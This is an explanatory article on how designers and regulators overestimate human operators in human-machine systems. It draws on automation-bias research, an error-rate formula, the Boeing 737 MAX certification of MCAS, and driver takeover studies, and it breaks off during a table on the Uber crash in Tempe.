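# The overestimation of human operators in human-machine systems and the under-regulation of their design

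## What designs and rules assume about operators, and what is measured

A radiologist examines a knee scan and decides whether it shows a lesion. A diagnostic program then displays its own verdict, and the radiologist can keep or change the first judgment before the diagnosis becomes final. If the program is wrong, the hospital relies on the radiologist to notice. People have similar duties in aircraft cockpits, in cars that steer themselves, in courts that use risk scores, and in companies where programmers approve the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Designers and lawmakers tend to treat such a person as a safeguard. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists and engineers have measured how well people do this kind of job, and the results often fall short of what the designs and laws assume.

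The operator of a machine is the person who uses, supervises or approves its output in a particular case, such as a pilot, driver, doctor, judge, caseworker, officer or software developer. The two form a hybrid human-machine system if the result depends on both the machine's output and the operator's action. A decision support system, such as the knee program, is a machine that only supplies information, a score or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision.

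Assumed performance is what a design, safety assessment or rule assumes the operator will do, and how quickly and reliably. Observed performance is what operators did, as measured in experiments, in service or in accident investigations. Two rates capture much of the difference. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the operator notices and corrects. The wrong-override rate is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the operator replaces with wrong ones. A designer can assume a catch rate close to 100% without stating it.

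Laws usually use the term "human oversight" for an arrangement in which a person can monitor, correct or stop a machine. An arrangement can meet that description even if the person performs badly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) therefore set out what a person needs in order to reduce risk: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. A person whose stop button does not work lacks the power to change the outcome. Control over one's conduct includes staying attentive, and their example of someone who lacks it is a person supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

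### Approving, monitoring and taking over

An operator who approves recommendations sees only a finished output to accept or reject. The work takes short spells of attention, repeated over many cases, and the time for each depends largely on how many are waiting. Knowledge is the harder requirement, because the operator needs some way of judging the case that does not come from the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about control rooms in the process industries. She observed that a computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot retrace its reasoning in real time and can only check whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgment is inadequate for the decision, the operator has no sound basis for that check either, and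 Bainbridge called the task impossible. Her argument is weaker where the operator's judgment is about as good as the machine's, as in much medical decision support.

Monitoring a running system requires continuous attention, but Bainbridge concluded from the vigilance experiments Mackworth published in 1950 that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect abnormal readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants have tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has to know what the correct readings are at each moment, which is hard when they change from hour to hour. Worse, a good automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until the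 fault is beyond control.

An operator who takes over from a failed machine needs time and current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has had no such preparation, and either acts on minimal information or loses time gathering more. Manual skill also decays without use. A formerly expert operator may set the process swinging around its target value and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the swings. Bainbridge saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

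Many jobs combine these tasks. The driver of a partly automated car monitors for an hour and may then have to take over in seconds.

Bainbridge argues more generally that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including rare, abnormal situations that nobody could specify in advance. Automation also makes these difficult tasks harder by removing the routine control that kept operators practised and informed. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators seldom have to intervene. The irony in her title is that a remedy for human unreliability leaves the system dependent on people under conditions that make them less reliable. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend this criticism to training, procedures and design, the other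 usual remedies for operator error.

Bainbridge based her paper on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. The paper gives good reason to expect a gap between assumed and observed performance but does not estimate its size. However, she ended by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure.

### Automation bias, complacency and loss of awareness

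Later researchers named the ways operators fail. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, such as when a doctor overlooks a growth because the program did not mark it, and errors of commission, such as when a doctor removes harmless tissue because the program marked it. Complacency is reduced checking of a machine that is usually right, especially when other tasks compete for attention. Operators can also lose awareness of the system's state when they are out of the control loop, the cycle of acting, seeing the effect and adjusting. A person who is not steering does not build up the continuous understanding of the process that steering provides, and so is at a disadvantage when taking back control.

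Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when an operator has several things to do at once and the manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They also found that training and instructions had failed to prevent automation bias, which appeared in teams as well as in individuals. They attribute both problems to how operators direct their attention. Operators look where they expect to be needed, so they have little reason to watch a machine that is nearly always right. They watch more closely when the machine fails often. Checking less can therefore be a sensible use of limited attention most of the time, which may be why telling people to be careful has so little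 effect.

These findings come largely from older kinds of automation, but the pattern also appears with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in decisions that people make with AI assistance, including medical diagnoses, and notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and the operator's accountability. In one randomised experiment in the report, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

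*Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles with optional help from an AI. Hidden instructions made the AI's answers right or wrong at random. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that participants consulted the AI more than half the time and, when they did, mostly adopted its answer, even when it was wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback in the third experiment raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. That is a large effect, but people still accepted more than half of the faulty advice, and few operators are told immediately of every mistake at work. It is unclear how far results from people solving puzzles apply to professionals.

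*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, reports conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The study also describes a strict measure of automation bias, which counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then accepted a wrong output. This separates the machine's influence from ordinary human error, but it leaves out cases in which the person and the machine independently made the same mistake, which matter just as much for safety.

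Operators do catch errors, as Sterz and colleagues point out with examples from the literature, but they also err by trusting too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared respondents from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study could detect only errors of commission, so it may have missed part of the automation bias. Still, an account of operators is incomplete if it counts the errors they miss but ignores the correct outputs they override.

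### When an operator reduces errors

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the operator's catch rate and *f* the wrong-override rate, and suppose that whenever the operator corrects an error the correction is right. The operator misses a share 1 − *d* of the machine's errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs. The joint error rate is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without an operator it would be *e*. The operator therefore helps only if

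*e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*,

that is, only if the errors caught outnumber the errors introduced. If a question has just two possible answers, the supposition about corrections holds automatically. With more than two, an operator may spot an error and put another in its place, and the formula flatters the operator.

Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Its designer assumes that the operator will catch 90% of them and never override a correct output, which leaves 5 errors. Measurement then shows that the operator catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. The operator therefore misses 30 errors and adds 19, for a total of 49, almost as many as with no operator. Even a 2% rate of wrong overrides adds many errors because it applies to 950 correct outputs, while the catch rate applies to only 50 errors.

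By the same arithmetic, adding an operator to a good machine can increase errors. If the machine improves to 10 errors in 1,000 and the operator performs as before, the operator catches 4 and adds about 20, so the pair makes about 26 errors where the machine alone would make 10. The operator's behavior would probably change too, since people check less as a machine becomes more reliable.

In real data, the inequality holds in some cases and fails in others. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives an equivalent condition and applies its framework to seven clinical studies. In all seven, doctors gave a judgment before they saw the AI's. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee scans with a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists assessed video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI. The table compares the counts from these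 two studies with those from the invented case.

| | Invented, assumed | Invented, observed | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Machine errors | 50 | 50 | 306 | 2,865 |
| Errors caught | 45 | 20 | 203 | 1,199 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 19 | 249 | 424 |
| Errors remaining | 5 | 49 | 352 | 2,090 |

The share of an AI's errors that an operator catches, even when measured accurately, does not show by itself whether the operator is worth having. The radiologists caught 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% for the endoscopists, but they made the result worse than the AI alone because they turned 20% of its correct outputs into errors. The endoscopists did this to only 5.5% of correct outputs and improved the result.

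In four of the seven studies, the doctors' final decisions were more accurate than their unaided judgments but less accurate than the AI's. The first comparison shows that the AI helps doctors. Only the second tests whether doctors protect patients from the AI's errors, yet it is easy to offer the first, more flattering result in its place.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of over 41,000 human decisions, in ten datasets that range from skin cancer to fake videos. People rejected wrong advice 80% of the time when it conflicted with a view they had already formed. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, but its error conflicted with the person's first view in only 13% of all cases. In the rest, the person had made the same mistake and had no reason to object. Overall, people therefore caught roughly 45% of the AI's errors. They also adopted correct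 advice that contradicted their first view only 34% of the time, which by the same rough calculation means they spoiled about 18% of the AI's correct outputs. On average, they introduced more errors than they caught, although the balance differed between datasets.

A single measure of trust combines an operator's general readiness to accept advice with the ability to tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues separate the two. Warning operators to be more sceptical lowers their readiness to accept advice, which raises both *d* and *f*. Only a better ability to tell good advice from bad raises *d* without raising *f*, and the people in these datasets were poor at telling them apart.

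The formula is limited because it treats all errors alike. If a missed cancer is much worse than a needless biopsy, an operator who catches a few missed cancers and orders many needless biopsies may be worth having even if total errors rise. A designer can allow for this by weighting each kind of error by the harm it does, but the calculation still needs observed values of *d* and *f*.

### How an assumed operator weakens the rules

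Under-regulation here means placing weaker demands on a system's design, testing or use than its observed performance with real operators would justify. Overestimating operators is one of many possible causes, and it weakens these demands in one of three ways.

Exemption means that a rule does not apply because a person takes part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing, so a system whose output goes to a human decision-maker can fall outside it. This exemption does not require anyone to assume what share of errors the person catches, so the person's performance may never be examined.

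A discount leaves the rule in force but rates the hazard lower because the assessor assumes the operator will respond. When Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX airliner, it rated a malfunction of an automatic flight-control function as less severe than it proved to be because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter the malfunction quickly. The safety calculation directly includes the assumed performance, so an error in that assumption causes an error in the result.

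In substitution, a rule requires a person to be involved instead of setting a requirement for the machine. A statute might require an official to review every output of a fraud-detection program but set no limit on how many people the program may wrongly accuse. This will seem natural to lawmakers who expect a person and a machine together to give the best of both, while critics cited by Sterz and colleagues suspect that oversight can become a way to legitimise imperfect systems. With the invented machine and its 50 errors, the pair that leaves 49 errors would comply with such a statute just as the pair that leaves 5 would, because an official reviews the output in both.

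## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification that relied on a quick pilot response

Aircraft certification shows the discount in unusual detail because a manufacturer must rate the severity of each possible failure and justify the rating in writing. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX 8 of Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had underrated the severity of this malfunction, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had accepted the rating.

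The main study of what Boeing expected of pilots is *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB took part in both foreign investigations.

### How one sensor pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tend to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to offset the pitch-up tendency. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pilots normally adjust, or trim, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

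MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It trimmed the nose down when the angle-of-attack reading rose above a threshold, and moved the stabilizer back when the reading fell below it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again after five seconds. Repeating the command is reasonable when the sensor works, because a reading that stays high means the aircraft is still close to a stall. But a sensor stuck at a high value gives the same reading however far the nose has dropped, so MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after each correction by the pilot.

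The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used one sensor per flight, alternating between the two, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The sensors sit on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

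MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights seldom meet. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. Boeing's earlier MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46, required much less of the pilot. It used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power over the stabilizer, and the pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

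### From an assumed response to a "major" rating

In a functional hazard assessment, a manufacturer lists the ways a function can fail and rates each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. Boeing rated an uncommanded MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if it moved the stabilizer as far as MCAS could move it. A major failure may reduce the crew's control or add to their workload, but does not normally destroy the aircraft.

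Boeing told the NTSB which assumptions about pilots it had used. Four of them were:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
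- The crew follows the procedures it has learned by heart for dealing with the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models. The assumptions were consistent with two federal regulations on control systems and with AC 25-7C, the FAA's guide to flight testing. The FAA defined in that guide which control forces count as short-term, and wrote that "it is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to relieve them. The passage deals with how long a pilot must hold a heavy control, but contains no evidence about how long a pilot needs to work out why it has become heavy, especially when other things are going wrong.

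Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they knew from training in which the electric motor drives the stabilizer towards its limit. The procedure for a runaway is to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, cut power to the trim motor with two cutout switches, and trim by hand with a wheel. Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and identify a *continuous* nose-down input as a runaway. But a false MCAS activation was intermittent. It lasted up to ten seconds, stopped when the pilot used the trim switches, and started again five seconds later.

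The rating also determined how often the failure could acceptably occur. AC 25.1309-1A, the FAA's circular on system safety since 1988, set the limit at about one per 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and about one per billion for a catastrophic one. It had no separate figure for "hazardous" failures, but European guidance and a draft revision of the circular set a limit of one per 10 million.

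A major rating did not require Boeing to add redundancy, such as a second sensor for MCAS. A hazardous rating would have required Boeing to show that false activations were a hundred times rarer, which would have been hard with a single exposed sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled the design out, because the FAA's fail-safe principle does not allow the failure of one component to lead to a catastrophe.

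A short calculation shows how much the major rating demanded of pilots. Suppose that false activations occur at the major limit, once in 100,000 flight hours, and that the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails to deal with one. With a catch rate *d*, the probability of a crash per flight hour is then

10⁻⁵ × (1 − *d*).

This stays within the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophes only if the crew fails in no more than 1 activation in 10,000, so *d* must be at least 99.99%. Certification uses the expected response to choose the severity rating instead of multiplying the probabilities in this way, and the calculation then omits the possibility that the crew fails.

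Sources differ on what Boeing did when it made MCAS stronger in 2016. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing failed to re-run the safety assessments. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots try the revised function in a motion simulator and concluded that the rating did not need to change. Both may be right, since an international certification review found that Boeing had not updated its written preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS's extension to lower speeds.

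### A test without the alarms

Boeing tested its expectation on pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have moved it. The trim wheel turned, the control column grew heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate any particular cause.

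Besides activating MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also distorts the speed and altitude displays on one side of the cockpit, which triggers warnings that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree. Boeing's simulator test measured how pilots responded to a stabilizer moving by itself in an otherwise normal cockpit, but on the accident flights the stick shaker had been rattling since about take-off. The written assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not mention these additional alarms either.

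Flight recorders show how three crews responded when the fault occurred in service. Two of these crews flew the same Lion Air aircraft. The first landed it safely, and it crashed on its next flight with the second.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor read too high by | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| Stick shaker, and disagreeing speeds and altitudes | yes | yes | yes |
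| First automatic nose-down input | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| First response to it | trimmed nose up | trimmed nose up | partly trimmed nose up |
| Use of the cutout switches | after several inputs | none recorded | after the second input, later apparently reversed |
| Outcome | landed | 189 dead | 157 dead |

The crew of Lion Air 610 countered the first MCAS inputs and then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded each time with nose-up trim, but did not fully counter the last few inputs. Their repeated corrections show that they had noticed the movement, but they did not identify it as a runaway and cut power to the electric trim.

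The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the recorder data are consistent with the crew using them shortly after the second automatic input. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. They tried to trim by hand, but the air loads on the tail made the trim wheel hard to turn, according to Aviation Week. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which would have been impossible with the trim power off. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

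### Would better pilots have coped?

The strongest evidence for the view that better pilots would have prevented both crashes is the Lion Air crew that landed safely. They faced the same fault and alarms as the crew that crashed on the aircraft's next flight, and had no more information about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's approval. The existing procedure stopped the stabilizer movement, so the failure was survivable.

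Even so, the NTSB concluded that these pilots, like the crews of the other two flights, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They countered several automatic inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. They kept control long enough to find the cause, but did not recognise it at once. Indonesia's final accident report records that they also had help from an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit.

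Their success did not protect the next crew either. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but the NTSB's account of that conversation does not mention the automatic trimming.

One success in three is too small a sample to estimate a catch rate, but it is hard to reconcile with a rate of 99.99%. If crews failed once in 10,000 activations, two crashes would be expected only after about 20,000 activations, and the 737 MAX had been in airline service for 22 months when the second crash happened.

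After the first crash, the FAA still relied on pilots to respond correctly to a false angle-of-attack reading, although that response had just failed. Its emergency directive of 7 November 2018 described the effects of such a reading and instructed pilots to follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. People who blame the pilots can also cite this instruction, because the Ethiopian crew departed from it if they restored power. But the procedure relied on trimming by hand, and they were apparently struggling to do so. The directive also did not mention MCAS by name. Aviation Week reports that Boeing and the FAA had already decided that the software needed changing, but judged the risk too low to justify anything beyond the directive. The FAA defended the directive as an immediate response that re-emphasised the correct procedure.

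*Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (AIN, 2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, noted that the agency's report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. More skilled or better trained crews might have survived. Certification, however, should consider how the whole range of crews who will fly the aircraft can be expected to respond, and what happens when one of them responds badly. The NTSB cites a general view among experts that a design should limit the consequences of any human error. An aircraft that only above-average crews can save does not meet that requirement.

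### Boeing's evidence of slow responses

Boeing had seen a pilot respond slowly in its simulator six years before the first crash. On 1 November 2012, an engineer emailed colleagues about tests in which the stabilizer ran away during a tight turn. One test pilot, with good teamwork in the cockpit, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether pilots trained on the system would respond quickly enough for the failure to be rated hazardous, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that some would not.

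The second figure mattered because certification practice classes some failures as catastrophic if pilots take ten seconds or more to counter them, and catastrophic failures require specific design safeguards. Aviation Week reports that Boeing eventually settled on a response within four seconds, which helped put the failure in the major category. On the accident flights, the first automatic input lasted nine or ten seconds. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would have interrupted it less than halfway through, while the slower test pilot would have let it run to the end.

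The slow response in the 2012 tests should have prompted more tests with ordinary crews, because test pilots are highly skilled and knew what they were testing. A single response cannot show how often pilots would catch a failure, and the tests used an early concept of MCAS in an unusual manoeuvre. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several Boeing employees knew of the slow response and never told the FAA, which did not specifically require them to.

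Engineers also raised concerns about sensor failures and the repeated activation of MCAS. In December 2015 one of them asked by email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, the engineer recommended examining its repeated activation further. When another engineer asked what would happen with a faulty angle-of-attack reading, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. In a third exchange, about whether the repeated activation was a safety issue, the reply was that it probably was not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim.

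Participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 then decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, a false high reading would also trigger other systems, such as the stick shaker, and the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. The participants knew that the alarms would occur together, and took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS. The minutes record no discussion of whether the other alarms might make MCAS harder to recognise. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had judged that a crew could manage the condition with well-understood techniques.

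The committee's report was written by one party's staff and is severe in tone, but on these points it quotes Boeing's own emails. The emails show that some employees doubted the assumption that pilots would respond quickly, and that Boeing resolved these doubts by judgement, without repeating the test with the alarms switched on. They do not show that everyone at Boeing expected pilots to fail.

### Where the four seconds came from

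The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance, which presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure within that time. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, examined the guidance in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). As quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures for recognition and reaction times, and could not tell what the figures were based on. It added that accident analyses showed pilots taking significantly longer.

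Better evidence had been available since the early 1980s, when flight simulator studies timed pilots' responses to alerts that required immediate action. *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), reports that pilots took two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six to decide what to do and one or two to begin doing it, which led to a recommended allowance of eight to eleven seconds. On those figures, a typical pilot would still be deciding what to do after four seconds.

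Pilots' reaction times vary too much between situations for one figure to cover them all. In tests of a collision-avoidance system, pilots began to respond to its commands in one to seven seconds, and in under two when an earlier alert had prepared them. They can be far slower when the cause of a problem is unclear. In a French simulator study, an automatic function levelled the aircraft after the pilots had commanded a descent. Only 7 of the 16 pilots who completed the test assessed the situation correctly, taking 18 seconds on average.

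Cardosi and colleagues also warn that simulator results are a best case, because fatigue, workload and many other conditions affect pilots in service. They conclude that no valid method or data source can yet reliably predict how pilots will behave in actual operations. They add that professional test pilots are a poor guide, because experts diagnose problems differently from less experienced people. Boeing's simulator test therefore probably overestimated how well pilots would respond, both because it left out the alarms and because it was a simulation.

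### Reforms since the crashes

In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to:

1. require Boeing to reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that assumed immediate and appropriate pilot action, allow for the effect of all possible alerts, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might act otherwise;
2. require the same of manufacturers for all other American transport aircraft types;
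3. notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own processes;
4. develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures;
5. write those methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits;
6. develop design standards for diagnostic tools that help pilots see which failure matters most;
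7. require such tools on transport aircraft.

Under these recommendations, manufacturers could still assume that pilots would respond, but they would have to support that assumption with evidence and limit the damage if pilots did not. Sumwalt (2019) told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that Indonesia's investigators had repeated all seven recommendations in their final report and added 25 of their own.

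This gap in method was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design and called for better ways to validate expected responses. The international panel also found "very few human factors and human system integration experts" on the FAA's certification staff, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet*.

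Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law bars the FAA from certifying a new aircraft type unless the assumptions about pilot response time are realistic, according to an FAA summary (2021). The FAA's *N 8110.120* explains that manufacturers of transport aircraft must also disclose safety-critical information, and that the FAA must set milestones during certification to check whether a system has changed enough to need a new assessment. These provisions address the unreported simulator result and the late strengthening of MCAS.

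The law also changed who takes part in the FAA's operational evaluations, which help determine the training pilots need for a new aircraft. They must now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience and pilots from foreign airlines. FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed the airline pilots, but several worried that foreign crews would make results harder to interpret, because the FAA does not control their training and because language and culture affect performance. The tests usually involve only two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots, so a single unusual crew can distort the result. However, American manufacturers sell to airlines around the world, whose crews vary in the same ways, so excluding foreign crews would make the tests a worse estimate of performance in service. Testing more crews would be a better remedy, though it would be expensive.

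The new system safety rule took effect on 26 September 2024. It mainly addresses latent failures, which go undetected when they occur and become dangerous in combination with another failure. On the 737 MAX flights, by contrast, the sensor fault produced many warnings, and crews had difficulty interpreting them. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that introduced the rule, lists four NTSB recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014 that the rule addresses, but none of the seven from 2019. In the 2014 recommendation, which is still relevant, the NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. The revised circular that accompanies the rule contains guidance on this.

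Guidance on reaction times has taken longer. After the crashes, a working group of aircraft manufacturers chose pilot response time as one of twelve topics for its recommendations, according to their trade association, GAMA (2023). In early 2024 the FAA was still compiling data on pilot performance. It later aimed to revise its guidance on determining pilot reaction times in failure scenarios by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether the FAA has issued that guidance. The 2020 law requires realistic assumptions about pilots, but without that guidance, manufacturers and the FAA decide case by case what counts as realistic.

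## Driver assistance: the driver as the backup

Carmakers rely on drivers to step in when automation fails, much as Boeing relied on pilots, but drivers have far less training and usually no colleague to help them work out what is wrong. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, and in two of them the driver is the backup. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues describe both in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to intervene immediately. At Level 3, the car also watches the road, so the driver may read or watch a film but has to take over when the car issues a request.

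Level 2 relies on the driver to pay attention for the whole journey, notice failures that occur without an alarm, and react in whatever time the hazard allows. The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge drew on give little reason to expect this on a long, uneventful drive. Level 3 does not rely on the driver to watch the road, but the driver still has to be awake, notice the takeover request, make sense of the traffic and regain control within the time budget, which is the interval between the request and the point where the system reaches its limit.

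### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested. A takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. Drivers who had more time generally took longer, so a long takeover time can reflect a driver's choice to check the mirrors first.

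Holding a phone or similar device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first, but on the road the first real emergency may come after months without one.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much averages differ between conditions, but individual drivers also vary within each condition. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 papers and warn that a time budget based on the mean leaves slow responders without enough time. In one experiment they list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times are skewed, so a few drivers take far longer than most. If the times in that experiment followed a lognormal distribution, a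 standard skewed curve, about 1 driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and about 1 in 125 more than 10.

It is unclear whether such experiments make drivers look faster or slower than they are. The averages omit participants who never reacted, which makes drivers look faster, but nearly all the experiments used simulators, where people may feel too little danger to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars that four manufacturers were testing. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on rare extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Speed is also an incomplete measure, since some drivers who respond quickly brake or swerve dangerously.

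Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when the time budget exceeds the time they need, but worse when it is much longer, partly because they can mistake an early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This would suit drivers better than a fixed budget if the prediction is reliable.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

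On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to drive the whole route by itself, but it was still under development, so the operator in the driver's seat had essentially the same duties as a Level 2 driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator.

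| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | no detection yet | looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | reclassifies her repeatedly and predicts no collision | still looking down |
| 1.2 | predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | still looking down |
| about 1 | still holding back braking | looks up |
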